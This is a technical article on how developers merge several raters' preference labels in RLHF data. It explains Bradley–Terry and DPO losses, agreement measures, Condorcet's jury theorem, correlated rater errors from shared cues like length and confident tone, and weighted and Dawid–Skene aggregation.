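# Combining several raters' labels in RLHF preference data: the evidence on reliability and bias

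## How preference labels are collected, combined and used

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Developers apply it after pre-training, when the model learns to predict the next words in a very large collection of text. A model that has only been pre-trained tends to reproduce the patterns of that text, including the harmful ones. Developers would prefer qualities such as clear summaries, sensible advice and a decent manner, but nobody has a rule that a computer could use to check for most of them. People can usually compare two responses and pick the one they think is better, and OpenAI and Anthropic have used such judgements to train ChatGPT and Claude.

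Raters make mistakes and disagree, so some developers show the same pair of responses to several raters and combine their labels. This could make the data more accurate by cancelling out individual mistakes. It could also leave in errors that most raters share, or discard a reasonable minority view. The result depends on how and when the developer combines the labels, and on what counts as a correct label.

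### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and the model produces two responses. Response A gives a figure and explains the risk, while response B gives only the figure. The prompt and its two responses are together called a comparison. Four people, called raters, read the comparison, and each gives a preference label of A, B or, if the developer allows it, a tie. Three choose A and one chooses B. The developer then computes a combined label from the four labels, which might be "A" or 0.75, the proportion of raters who chose A.

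In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) describes the simplest form of the process in four steps. Raters rank responses. If several raters judged the same responses, the developer merges their rankings. The developer then trains a reward model on the results, and this model can score any response, including ones no rater saw. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often.

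The reward model is typically a language model with a new output attached, so that it returns one number in place of text. To train it on votes, developers need a link between scores and choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves for ranking sports teams. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of the two responses. Then

P(a rater prefers A) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

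Equal scores give a probability of one half. A gap of 1.1 gives about 0.75, and a gap of 3 about 0.95. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing, and a score has no meaning by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the model as "deliberately minimal". It cites the simple loss the model yields as its advantage and does not claim that the model captures every reason why preferences vary.

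The loss is the number that training tries to make small. For a comparison in which the label favours response w over response l, it is

loss = −log σ(r(w) − r(l)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two responses have equal scores, 0.29 when the favoured response leads by 1.1, and 1.39 when it trails by 1.1. This is logistic regression on score differences. The method is still in use. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained eight reward models with this objective alone on 26 million comparisons, and the best of them beat all the open reward models of the time on seven benchmarks.

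Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It keeps the same loss but computes the score from the language model itself:

r(y) = β · log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training assigns to response y, π₀(y) is the probability from a frozen copy of the initial model, and β is a constant that controls how strongly training keeps the model near that copy. Training on a label of "A" raises the probability of A relative to B, measured against the frozen copy. The two methods hardly differ for merging votes, since both put a label and a difference between two scores into the same formula.

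### Where the votes can merge

If three raters vote for A and one votes for B, the developer can merge the votes by majority before training and keep only the label "A". The loss is then −log σ(d), where d is the reward gap r(A) − r(B). This loss keeps falling as d grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. A vote of four to none produces the same label. More elaborate methods can also merge votes before training. The Dawid–Skene model, for example, estimates the true labels and each rater's pattern of errors together.

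A second possibility is to merge inside the loss. The developer keeps the proportion p = 0.75 as a soft label and uses

loss = −p · log σ(d) − (1 − p) · log σ(−d).

The loss is smallest when σ(d) equals p, which here means a gap of 1.1, and it rises if training pushes the gap further. A developer can also multiply the loss by a confidence weight, which makes some labels or comparisons count more than others.

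The developer can also leave the votes unmerged and use each one as its own training example. The four examples together contribute −3 · log σ(d) − log σ(−d), which is four times the soft-label loss, so both methods pull the scores towards the same point. They differ only in that, with unmerged votes, a comparison with four votes weighs four times as much as a comparison with one, unless the developer divides by the number of votes.

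A less obvious consequence concerns datasets with a single rater per comparison. If the developer had picked one of the four raters at random, the label would have been A with probability 0.75 and B with probability 0.25, and the average loss would again be the soft-label loss. One vote per comparison is therefore a noisier route to the target that soft labels have. Majority voting changes the target. It tells the reward model that A is better and discards the information that a quarter of the raters thought otherwise. (A real reward model fits millions of comparisons with shared parameters and never reaches the ideal gap on each one, so how much this matters in practice is a question for experiments.)

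### What the formula assumes about raters

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the conditions raters must meet for the Bradley–Terry formula to describe their votes. Every response must have a fixed true score, so each comparison has an unobserved correct answer. Each rater must perceive that score with a personal deviation added and choose the response that seems to score higher. The difference between a rater's deviations for the two responses must follow a logistic distribution across raters, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero. Under those conditions, the share of raters who choose A over B is exactly σ(r(A) − r(B)).

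The assumption that raters' deviations from the true score are centred on zero is important. Suppose that every rater, on top of any personal quirks, adds the same amount c to the score of the longer response. If A is longer, the probability that a rater prefers A is σ(r(A) + c − r(B)), and the best-fitting reward model learns the true score plus a bonus for length. We can't separate that bonus from real quality using the votes alone. Hiring more raters with the same preference for length makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

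### Reliability, accuracy and bias

That example depends on the difference between reliability, accuracy and bias, which the literature does not always keep distinct. Reliability is how consistently a rater, or a combined label, gives the same answer. Accuracy is how often the answer is right, which presupposes that a right answer exists. Bias is an error or leaning in a consistent direction, and adding raters who share it does not average it out. In statistical models of raters, "reliability" means the probability that a rater reports the assumed true preference, which is closer to accuracy.

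Below are the votes of two invented panels of three raters on four comparisons. Response A is the longer one each time.

| Comparison | Right answer | Panel 1 votes | Panel 1 majority | Panel 2 votes | Panel 2 majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A, A, B | A | A, A, A | A |
| 2 | B | B, A, B | B | A, A, A | **A (wrong)** |
| 3 | A | B, A, A | A | A, A, A | A |
| 4 | B | B, B, B | B | B, B, B | B |

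Each of the six raters is right three times out of four. In panel 1, the raters make their mistakes on different comparisons, so the majority is always right, even though any two raters agree only half the time. In panel 2, all three raters wrongly prefer the same long response, so they always agree, but their majority is right no more often than each rater alone. Developers normally don't have the "right answer" column for preference data, and without it they would probably prefer panel 2 because its raters agree.

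### Measuring agreement

Since right answers are scarce, developers mostly report agreement. Raw agreement is the share of comparisons on which two raters give the same label. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 comparisons. Both choose the first response on 50 and both choose the second on 20, so raw agreement is 70%. Only rater one chooses the first response on 10 of the others, and only rater two does on the remaining 20.

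Some of that would arise by luck. Rater one chose the first response 60 times and rater two 70 times, and two people choosing blindly at those rates would agree with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the room above chance the raters actually filled:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when comparing tasks that offer different numbers of options. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF project, the researchers picked the best of four texts and agreed about 60% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a later OpenAI project, hired raters chose between two summaries and agreed 72% of the time. If chance agreement is 25% in the first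 case and 50% in the second, the kappas are about 0.47 and 0.44, so agreement was slightly better in the first project despite its lower raw figure.

Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike, which wastes information if raters also report how much better a response is. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, for instance, uses a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Quadratic-weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale, so ratings of −3 and +3 get a weight of 36, while ratings of −1 and +1 get a weight of 4. Ratings of −3 and −1 also get a weight of 4, even though both raters prefer the first response. A high weighted kappa therefore shows that raters give similar numbers, but it is weaker evidence that they prefer the same response in close cases.

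### How many raters developers use

The summarization project gave most comparisons to one rater. Each rater also received 10–20% of their questions from a shared pool, so that the researchers could measure agreement and show raters where they differed. On the comparisons with enough overlap, taking the most common answer of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Despite this gain, the team kept collecting one label per comparison so that the same raters could cover more comparisons.

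HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, and PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 raters from many countries, also have one rater per prompt, according to the table of datasets in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). *ResponseRank* (2025) used a dataset with four votes per comparison but kept only one at random, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". Older papers across machine learning often didn't report whether several people had labelled each item. The best count is from *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021), a review in which 31 of 45 papers with new human labels gave no indication of this.

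Datasets with several raters per comparison became prominent in 2024. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), NVIDIA used up to five raters per sample and kept the labels of the three who agreed most. MultiPref has four raters for each of its 10,461 comparisons, two with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers, and its official labels follow the majority. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that raters' preferences diverged in about 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. *Cultivating Pluralism* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, which includes a small subset of 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each and keeps these raters' answers separate.

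*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest recent account of a merging rule. The researchers collected three to five labels for each of some 40,000 comparisons. They drop a comparison if any rater judged both responses invalid. For each remaining comparison, they keep the three labels closest to one another. If those three lie more than two points apart, they drop the comparison; otherwise they average the labels and round the result. Suppose five raters answer −3, −1, +1, +2 and +2, where negative scores favor the first response and positive scores favor the second. The rule keeps +1, +2 and +2, which gives a combined label of +2. That label doesn't show that two of the five raters preferred the first response, one of them strongly.

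Wang and colleagues report a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.89 for the filtered labels and credit the filtering for part of it. It is hard to tell how much the filtering contributed, but it can raise agreement dramatically. If five raters chose between two options by tossing coins, at least three would always match, so keeping the three labels that agree most would give perfect agreement even though nobody had read the responses. HelpSteer3's case is much less extreme because it uses a finer scale and recruited raters carefully, but 0.89 still measures agreement only among the labels that were kept and is little guide to how far the raters agreed before filtering.

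*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using three raters per comparison, at $2 to $5 per comparison, and discarding comparisons with less than 70% agreement. If agreement means the majority's share, this rule keeps only unanimous comparisons, because three raters choosing between two responses can otherwise only split two to one, which is 67% agreement.

OpenAI's *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used many more raters, collecting rankings and written criteria from about 17 participants per prompt on questions where values differ. In a follow-up study, the researchers merged the rankings by averaging each response's position. To score responses against the criteria, they multiplied each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If two criteria have the same average rating, one rated by sixteen people counts only twice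 as much as one rated by a single person, so criteria with few ratings still affect the score. The researchers also made a shorter set of up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and they warn that it often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among the participants.

Two other developments rely less on panels of human raters. Liu and colleagues used human-verified labels to guide and check a much larger set of labels from language models. They merged repeated answers within each model and then across models to reduce any single model's bias. Chatbot users have also become raters. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show ChatGPT asking a user to choose between two responses, and presume that the answer will train a reward model. Normally, only the person who wrote the prompt rates such a comparison,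 so there is no second label to check against. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes estimating how attentive each user is from that user's history of choices instead.

### What a correct combined label would be

These rules are all meant to produce a better label, which requires a standard for what counts as better. Coyne distinguishes three accounts of what raters contribute, and the same three-to-one vote means something different under each.

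On the extension account, raters stand in for the designers, who lack the time to judge every comparison, so the correct label is the one the designers would have chosen. Disagreement among raters is treated as noise, a majority vote is usually good enough, and designers may overrule any rater. Coyne places OpenAI's InstructGPT in this category because its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The 77% in the summarization project measures accuracy only in this sense. Even this standard is unreliable, since the project's researchers agreed with each other just 73% of the time on one subset of the summaries.

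The evidence account treats raters' labels as evidence about a fact, and the correct label depends on what that fact is. If the question is whether the figure for cooked rice is right, the correct label is whatever the facts support, even if three of four raters missed it. There is a good argument for majority voting here, because a majority of independent raters who are each right more often than not tends to be more accurate than any one of them. If the question is whether most people would find a joke offensive, the fact to estimate is how the community splits, so 0.75 could be exactly correct, and a label of "A" would lose that information. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses soft labels of this kind, defined as the fraction of raters who prefer a response.

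On the authority account, raters help decide how the system should behave because of whom they represent, and there is no independent answer for them to get right. A combined label is correct if it comes from a fair procedure among a random or representative group and the developer has agreed to treat the outcome as binding. Majority rule is a natural procedure, but Coyne thinks it needs its own moral argument, particularly where a minority would lose every time.

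Whether common practices make sense depends on which of these accounts applies. Filtering out the rater who disagrees, as the HelpSteer datasets do, makes sense if the aim is to recover a fact or the designers' view. If the aim is to learn what a population prefers, the filter removes the differences of opinion that the developer set out to measure. High kappa is desirable in the first case but irrelevant in the second. Coyne recommends splitting the task, with separate questions and merging rules for, say, factual accuracy and offensiveness. Otherwise, it is unclear what the merged label means. Raters told only to favour "helpful, truthful, and harmless" responses may be guessing at company policy, reporting community standards or giving their own opinion, and no merging rule can separate those answers afterwards. Coyne suggests that these different readings of the task may explain some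 of the low agreement in RLHF data. This is plausible, but the argument is based on reading the instructions, not on an experiment.

The authority account is the most demanding, as OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) illustrates. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, all required to read English, ranked responses to contested prompts. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. After an internal review, it adopted some of the changes that the rankings suggested, deferred others and rejected some on grounds of principle or feasibility. The exercise gave OpenAI evidence about what a varied group of people wanted, but the company kept the authority to decide.

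## What probability theory predicts for majority voting

The case for majority voting rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that one of the two responses is better, regardless of what the raters decide, and that each rater picks it with the same probability p, which is greater than one half. It also assumes that the raters err independently, so one rater's mistake on a comparison doesn't make another rater's mistake more or less likely. Under these assumptions, the majority of an odd-sized panel becomes more accurate as the panel grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

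With three raters, the majority is right if all three are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are. There are three ways to choose the rater who errs, each with probability p²(1 − p), so

P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

For p = 0.7 this is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784. The same counting gives the accuracy of larger panels:

| Raters | p = 0.6 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.700 | 0.800 |
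| 3 | 0.648 | 0.784 | 0.896 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.837 | 0.942 |
| 9 | 0.733 | 0.901 | 0.980 |

Voting is a poor substitute for good raters. Nine raters with p = 0.6 are less accurate together than one rater with p = 0.8. If p is below one half, voting lowers accuracy. For example, the majority vote of three raters with p = 0.4 is right only 35% of the time.

Voting can also do harm when raters differ in skill. If one rater is right with probability 0.9 and two others with probability 0.6, their majority is right 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to follow the first rater alone. (Weighting each vote by the log-odds of the rater's accuracy avoids this loss, provided the developer knows the accuracies.)

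The theorem assumes that a right answer exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), that answer can depend on social conventions or moral facts, as long as the vote itself doesn't create it. The assumption therefore holds on Coyne's extension and evidence accounts. The theorem doesn't apply on the authority account, because there the vote creates the answer.

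### Ties and even-sized panels

Condorcet's result is for odd panels because even ones can tie. MultiPref's four-rater panels therefore need a rule for ties. If a developer uses two raters and tosses a coin when they disagree, the combined label is right with probability p² + p(1 − p) = p, the accuracy of one rater. Similarly, four raters are only as accurate as three, and six as accurate as five. A fourth vote matters only when the first three split two to one and the fourth rater sides with the minority. The coin toss then corrects a wrong majority as often as it overturns a right one.

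Developers can also drop the ties. At p = 0.7, four raters tie on 26% of comparisons, and their majority is right on 89% of the rest, compared with 78% of all comparisons when coin tosses break the ties. However, the dropped comparisons are lost from the data, and in practice they will tend to be the close ones.

Averaging ratings can produce ties even when raters aren't allowed to choose one. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, did not let their three to five raters call two valid responses equally good, because they wanted raters to look harder for small differences. But they then averaged the ratings and rounded the result. Ratings of −1, −1 and +1 average to −0.33, which rounds to zero even though two of the three raters preferred the same response. They dropped all comparisons that rounded to zero, which made up 22% of the total.

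### From agreement to accuracy

Developers rarely know p, but Condorcet's assumptions let them work it out from agreement. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

a = p² + (1 − p)².

Solving for p and taking the solution above one half gives p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. Even if raters agree on only 63% of comparisons, p is about 0.755, and a three-rater vote would be right about 85% of the time.

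The summarization project offers a rough check. Its raters' 72% agreement implies p of about 0.83. If the researchers were equally accurate, a three-rater majority should agree with a researcher on about 78% of comparisons, close to the observed 77%.

This is weaker support than it seems, because the calculation uses only how often raters agree, not how often they are right. The formula gives 63% agreement for both p = 0.245 and p = 0.755, so the developer has to assume that raters are right more often than not. More importantly, raters who make the same mistakes agree more often than the formula allows for, which leads the developer to overestimate p. For panel 2 in the previous section, the formula would give an accuracy of 100% instead of 75%. The researchers in the summarization project may likewise have shared some of their raters' mistakes.

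### When a cue misleads everyone

Suppose that on 85% of comparisons each rater is right with probability 0.8. On the other 15%, the worse response is longer and sounds more confident, which lowers the probability to 0.3. Raters' votes on any given comparison are independent. A single rater is right 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 72.5% of the time. The last column below shows what Condorcet's theorem would predict from that average alone.

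| Raters | Ordinary comparisons | Misleading comparisons | All comparisons | Prediction from p = 0.725 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.216 | 0.794 | 0.815 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.163 | 0.825 | 0.868 |
| 9 | 0.980 | 0.099 | 0.848 | 0.929 |
| Very many | 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 1 |

Going from one rater to three raises overall accuracy by seven points but lowers accuracy on the misleading comparisons by eight. Both effects follow from Condorcet's theorem, because majority voting amplifies the raters' tendency to be right or wrong. Out of 1,000 comparisons, a single rater makes about 170 mistakes on the ordinary ones and 105 on the misleading ones, while a majority vote of nine raters makes about 17 and 135. The combined labels contain far fewer mistakes, but nearly all the remaining ones favour long, confident responses, a pattern that a reward model can learn.

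On a misleading comparison, the expected share of votes for the better response stays at 0.3 however many raters vote. A soft label records that share, so it keeps the shared bias at its original strength, while a majority label amplifies it. Dropping ties also amplifies the bias. With four raters, the majority is right on only 11% of the misleading comparisons that remain.

A developer who looked only at agreement would notice none of this. Two raters in this example agree 66.5% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts that a three-rater vote is right 88% of the time, but the true figure is 79%. Checking the combined labels against those of another person who responds to the same cue wouldn't reveal the problem either. On the misleading comparisons, moving from one rater to three raises agreement with such a person from 58% to 61%, while accuracy falls from 30% to 22%.

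According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who never interact still cast correlated votes, because they see the same evidence and share a language and habits of thought. Raters who work alone therefore don't err independently. Dietrich and List (2004) apply this idea to courts in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. If the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene, every juror sees the same misleading hair. An observer who knows that a defendant is guilty and learns that ten jurors have voted to acquit should expect the eleventh to do the same, because the ten votes suggest that the evidence is misleading. Dietrich and List prove that as the jury grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below one.

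Raters are in much the same position, since they all read the same two responses. If one response cites a court case that the model invented, and nobody looks it up, a hundred raters have no more evidence than one. In Dietrich and List's account, new, independent evidence for each juror would restore Condorcet's result. Raters might get such evidence by checking the claims against different sources.

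Adding raters can reduce overall accuracy. In the example, accuracy peaks at about 85.4% with fifteen raters and then falls back towards 85%, because the majority is by then almost always right on the ordinary comparisons but is still getting worse on the misleading ones. This decline is too small to matter in practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a decline can't happen if, for any given margin, the probability of a right vote is above one half by that margin at least as often as it is below one half by that margin. The example doesn't meet this condition, since the probability is 0.3 on 15% of comparisons and never 0.7.

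### How many independent raters a panel is worth

Statisticians often summarize shared errors with one number. If ρ is the average correlation between two raters' errors, a panel of n raters has an effective size of

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The formula gives the number of independent raters whose share of right votes would vary as much as the panel's. It equals n when ρ = 0 and 1 when ρ = 1, and it approaches 1/ρ as n grows. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that at a correlation of 0.1, a committee of a thousand is equivalent to about ten independent voters. In the example above, ρ is about 0.16, so three raters are equivalent to 2.3 independent raters, nine are equivalent to 3.9, and no panel is equivalent to more than about 6.3.

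The accuracy of a three-person majority also falls as ρ rises. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) derives a formula for the case in which the chance of a right vote varies between items according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1:

M(ρ) = p(p + ρ(1 − p))(3 − 2p + ρ(2p − 1)) / (1 + ρ).

For p = 0.7, accuracy is 78.4% with independent errors, 74.5% at ρ = 0.2 and 71.4% at ρ = 0.5. A modest correlation of 0.2 thus removes almost half of the gain from adding two more raters.

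Panels with nearly the same effective size can still err differently. Suppose raters are right with probability 0.9 on half the comparisons and 0.55 on the other half. The average is again 0.725 and the correlation, at 0.15, is almost unchanged, but raters are now more likely to be right than wrong on every comparison, so the majority's error rate would fall toward zero as the panel grew. *Odds Law* proves that, in the limit, the majority's error rate equals the share of cases in which shared factors push voters' probability of being right below one half. A developer would need to know that share, which can't be determined from agreement or ρ.

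Most of the recent measurements of ρ come from panels of language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority of 100 human labels as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority was right on 72% of items, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on roughly 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. On a set of 1,000 preference comparisons, the panel was right 92.7% of the time and its best member 95.5%.

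A panel with a low effective size can still beat each of its members. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, reports this for a panel of 21 judge configurations that were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a judge from a new family added more than another from the same family.

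Kohli also estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, which implies correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16. These low correlations can't rule out the problem in the example, because the estimate counts a person as wrong only for disagreeing with the human majority. A mistake that most people make therefore counts as a right answer. The estimate also draws labels at random from a pool for each item, so it leaves out any tendency of particular people to err together.

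### Cues that human raters share

How much this matters for preference data depends on whether real cues lead most raters to prefer the worse response. Length is the most obvious candidate. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of responses in several languages, human raters slightly preferred the longer response, a little more than language-model judges did. This is weak evidence that length misled them, since the longer responses may have been better.

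Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, come closer to separating the two. They prompted a model to write legal documents at three levels of quality and asked practising lawyers to compare them. The better document was almost always the longer one. For 300 of these comparisons, they then had the model rewrite the weaker document to be longer than the better one, and 12 of the lawyers judged the pairs again. The share of choices that favoured the document meant to be better fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, with a 95% confidence interval for the drop of 11 to 41 points.

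If 43.7% held for every comparison, a three-lawyer majority would choose the intended better document only 41% of the time. But the figure is an average over documents that differ. The longer versions may also have contained useful extra analysis, and Yang and colleagues warn that their experiment doesn't separate a bias towards length from a preference for substance. The experiment does show that length, or something that comes with it, can influence experienced professionals strongly enough to reverse the intended ranking.

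The evidence on confident tone has a better standard of truth. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used hidden instructions to make models answer either assertively or cautiously. About four crowdworkers marked the errors in each response, and their most common answer became the combined label. The researchers checked a subset themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more when the response was assertive. They even found more factual errors in the cautious responses than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. So combining several labels did not remove the effect of tone. However, the researchers knew what they were testing, which could have influenced their marks, and the crowdworkers judged errors in individual responses instead of choosing between two. Ratings of assertiveness also had a correlation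 of 0.68 with ratings of overall quality, though better answers may just sound more assured.

Other suspected cues seem to have weaker effects on people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that humans favoured sycophantic responses, which tell users what they want to hear, only about half the time, compared with 75–85% for language model evaluators. The roughly even split gives no sign of a general human preference for sycophancy, but most people could still favour it on particular questions.

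Raters may favor a response because of its position on the screen, which developers can control. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues found that raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5%, although stronger models may have written more of the second responses. If all raters see the responses in the same order, any position bias favors the same response for all of them, and voting preserves it. Randomizing the order separately for each rater makes the bias favor different responses for different raters, so voting can average it out.

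Developers can't shuffle length or tone in this way, but they can try to model a cue's influence. In *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019) assume that a rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula with some probability and otherwise responds to listed features such as screen position or page design. In one test, raters on a platform owned by the search company Yandex compared Google's first page of results with Yandex's fifth. The researchers then added simulated raters who always chose the left-hand page. Their method still ranked Google's page higher, as did the plain Bradley–Terry model, while the other methods they tried failed in at least some conditions. To use the method, a developer must list the cues in advance and know that they are irrelevant to quality. This is true of screen position, but a longer answer is sometimes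 better for what it adds, so a model that treated length as pure bias would discard information about quality.

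## How Bayesian and confidence-weighted methods work

Majority voting gives every rater the same weight, which wastes information when some raters are better than others. In 1982, Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best rule for someone who knows how reliable each rater is. Developers usually don't know this, so most later methods estimate it from the same labels they combine.

### Raters of known reliability

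Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, set out the rule and its assumptions. Rater i reports the true preference with known probability p_i, raters err independently, and A and B are equally likely to be the better response before anyone votes. If A is better, rater i votes for A with probability p_i. If B is better, rater i votes for A with probability 1 − p_i. A vote for A therefore multiplies the odds that A is better by p_i / (1 − p_i), and a vote for B divides them by the same amount. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum, so each vote gets the weight

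w_i = log(p_i / (1 − p_i)),

and the developer picks the response with the larger total. Under these assumptions no other rule is right more often.

The panel from the previous section has one rater with a reliability of 0.9 and two with 0.6, and its plain majority is right 79% of the time. The log-odds weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the two weaker raters can never outvote the best one, and the weighted vote is right 90% of the time, the same as the best rater alone. It would take six agreeing raters at 0.6 to overrule the one at 0.9. If the reliabilities are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, the two weaker raters can outvote the best one. The weighted vote then gives the same labels as a plain majority and is right 83% of the time, against 80% for the best rater alone. A rater at 0.5 gets a weight of zero, and a rater at 0.4 gets a negative weight, so that a vote for A counts as evidence for B.

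*Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) shows that with only two raters, the rule always follows the better one. The weaker rater never changes the label, but changes how sure the developer should be of it. If the raters are 90% and 60% accurate, the label is right 93% of the time when they agree and 86% when they disagree.

The weights produce a probability as well as a label. If the rater with accuracy 0.9 votes for A and the two with accuracy 0.6 vote for B, the odds for A are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1, so the probability that A is better is 0.8, even though only one of the three raters chose it.

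### Estimating reliability

Suppose a rater has answered m test questions with known answers and got k right. The obvious estimate of p is k/m, but a rater who got three out of three would then have infinite weight and outvote everyone else. Berend and Kontorovich avoid this with a beta prior, an assumption about how reliabilities vary before anyone sees the test results. The weight becomes

log((α + k) / (β + m − k)),

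where α and β describe the prior. With α = β = 1, which makes every reliability from 0 to 1 equally likely in advance, three out of three gives a weight of 1.39, the same as for a rater known to be right 80% of the time. Thirty out of thirty gives 3.43. This rule is the best possible if the prior is correct. Without a prior, Berend and Kontorovich point out, no rule is best for every set of true reliabilities.

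Preference data seldom come with known answers. The previous section worked out accuracy from agreement instead, for raters who are all equally accurate. If two independent raters have different accuracies p₁ and p₂, their agreement rate a satisfies

2a − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

This is one equation with two unknowns. Adding a third rater gives three equations with three unknowns. Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of comparisons, raters 1 and 3 on 66%, and raters 2 and 3 on 62%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64 and p₁ = 0.9. The same method gives p₂ = 0.8 and p₃ = 0.7. More general models also need three raters with enough comparisons in common, according to the survey *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024).

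The square root can also be negative, which would mean the three raters are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. This solution fits the agreement rates equally well but reverses every combined label, a problem statisticians call label switching. More data of this kind can't rule out the negative solution, but we can rule it out if we know that one rater is right more often than wrong.

### The Dawid–Skene model

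Dawid and Skene's 1979 model assumes that each comparison has a latent true preference t. It describes each rater with a confusion matrix C, whose entry C(t, k) is the probability that the rater reports k when the true preference is t. The prior π(t) is the share of comparisons whose true preference is t. The model also assumes that raters err independently given the true preference, and that each rater's matrix is the same for all comparisons.

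Expectation-maximization (EM) finds the matrices and the true answers together by repeating two steps:

- **E-step.** For each comparison, compute the probability of each possible truth t. It is proportional to π(t) multiplied by C(t, k) for every rater who voted, where k is that rater's vote.
- **M-step.** Re-estimate each matrix by counting. C(t, k) is the share of the rater's comparisons with truth t on which the rater answered k, where each comparison counts in proportion to the probability that its truth is t. The new π(t) is the average of those probabilities.

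The M-step scores each rater against the current guesses as if those guesses were correct. If each rater's reliability is the same whichever answer is true, and the prior is even, the E-step is the log-odds vote described above.

Suppose three raters judge the same twenty comparisons, and the developer always calls the longer response A. The algorithm starts from initial guesses, which are usually the majority labels, according to *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016).

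| Votes of raters 1, 2, 3 | Number of comparisons | Majority | Probability that A is better after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 6 | A | 0.98 |
| A, A, B | 1 | A | 0.88 |
| A, B, A | 2 | A | 0.80 |
| B, A, A | 1 | A | **0.44** |
| A, B, B | 1 | B | 0.31 |
| B, A, B | 2 | B | 0.08 |
| B, B, A | 5 | B | 0.05 |
| B, B, B | 2 | B | 0.01 |

The majority favours A in ten comparisons and B in ten, so the prior is one half for each. Measured against the majority labels, rater 1 is right on 90% of both the A and the B comparisons, and rater 2 is right on 80% of both. Rater 3 is right on 90% of the A comparisons but only 50% of the B comparisons, because this rater often picks the longer response even when it is worse.

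In the comparison with votes B, A, A, the votes have probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.072 if A is better and 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.090 if B is better. The probability that A is better is therefore 0.072 / 0.162 = 0.44, so the combined label changes to B even though two of the three raters chose A. In a second round the probability falls to 0.31, because the new reliability estimates for raters 2 and 3 are lower.

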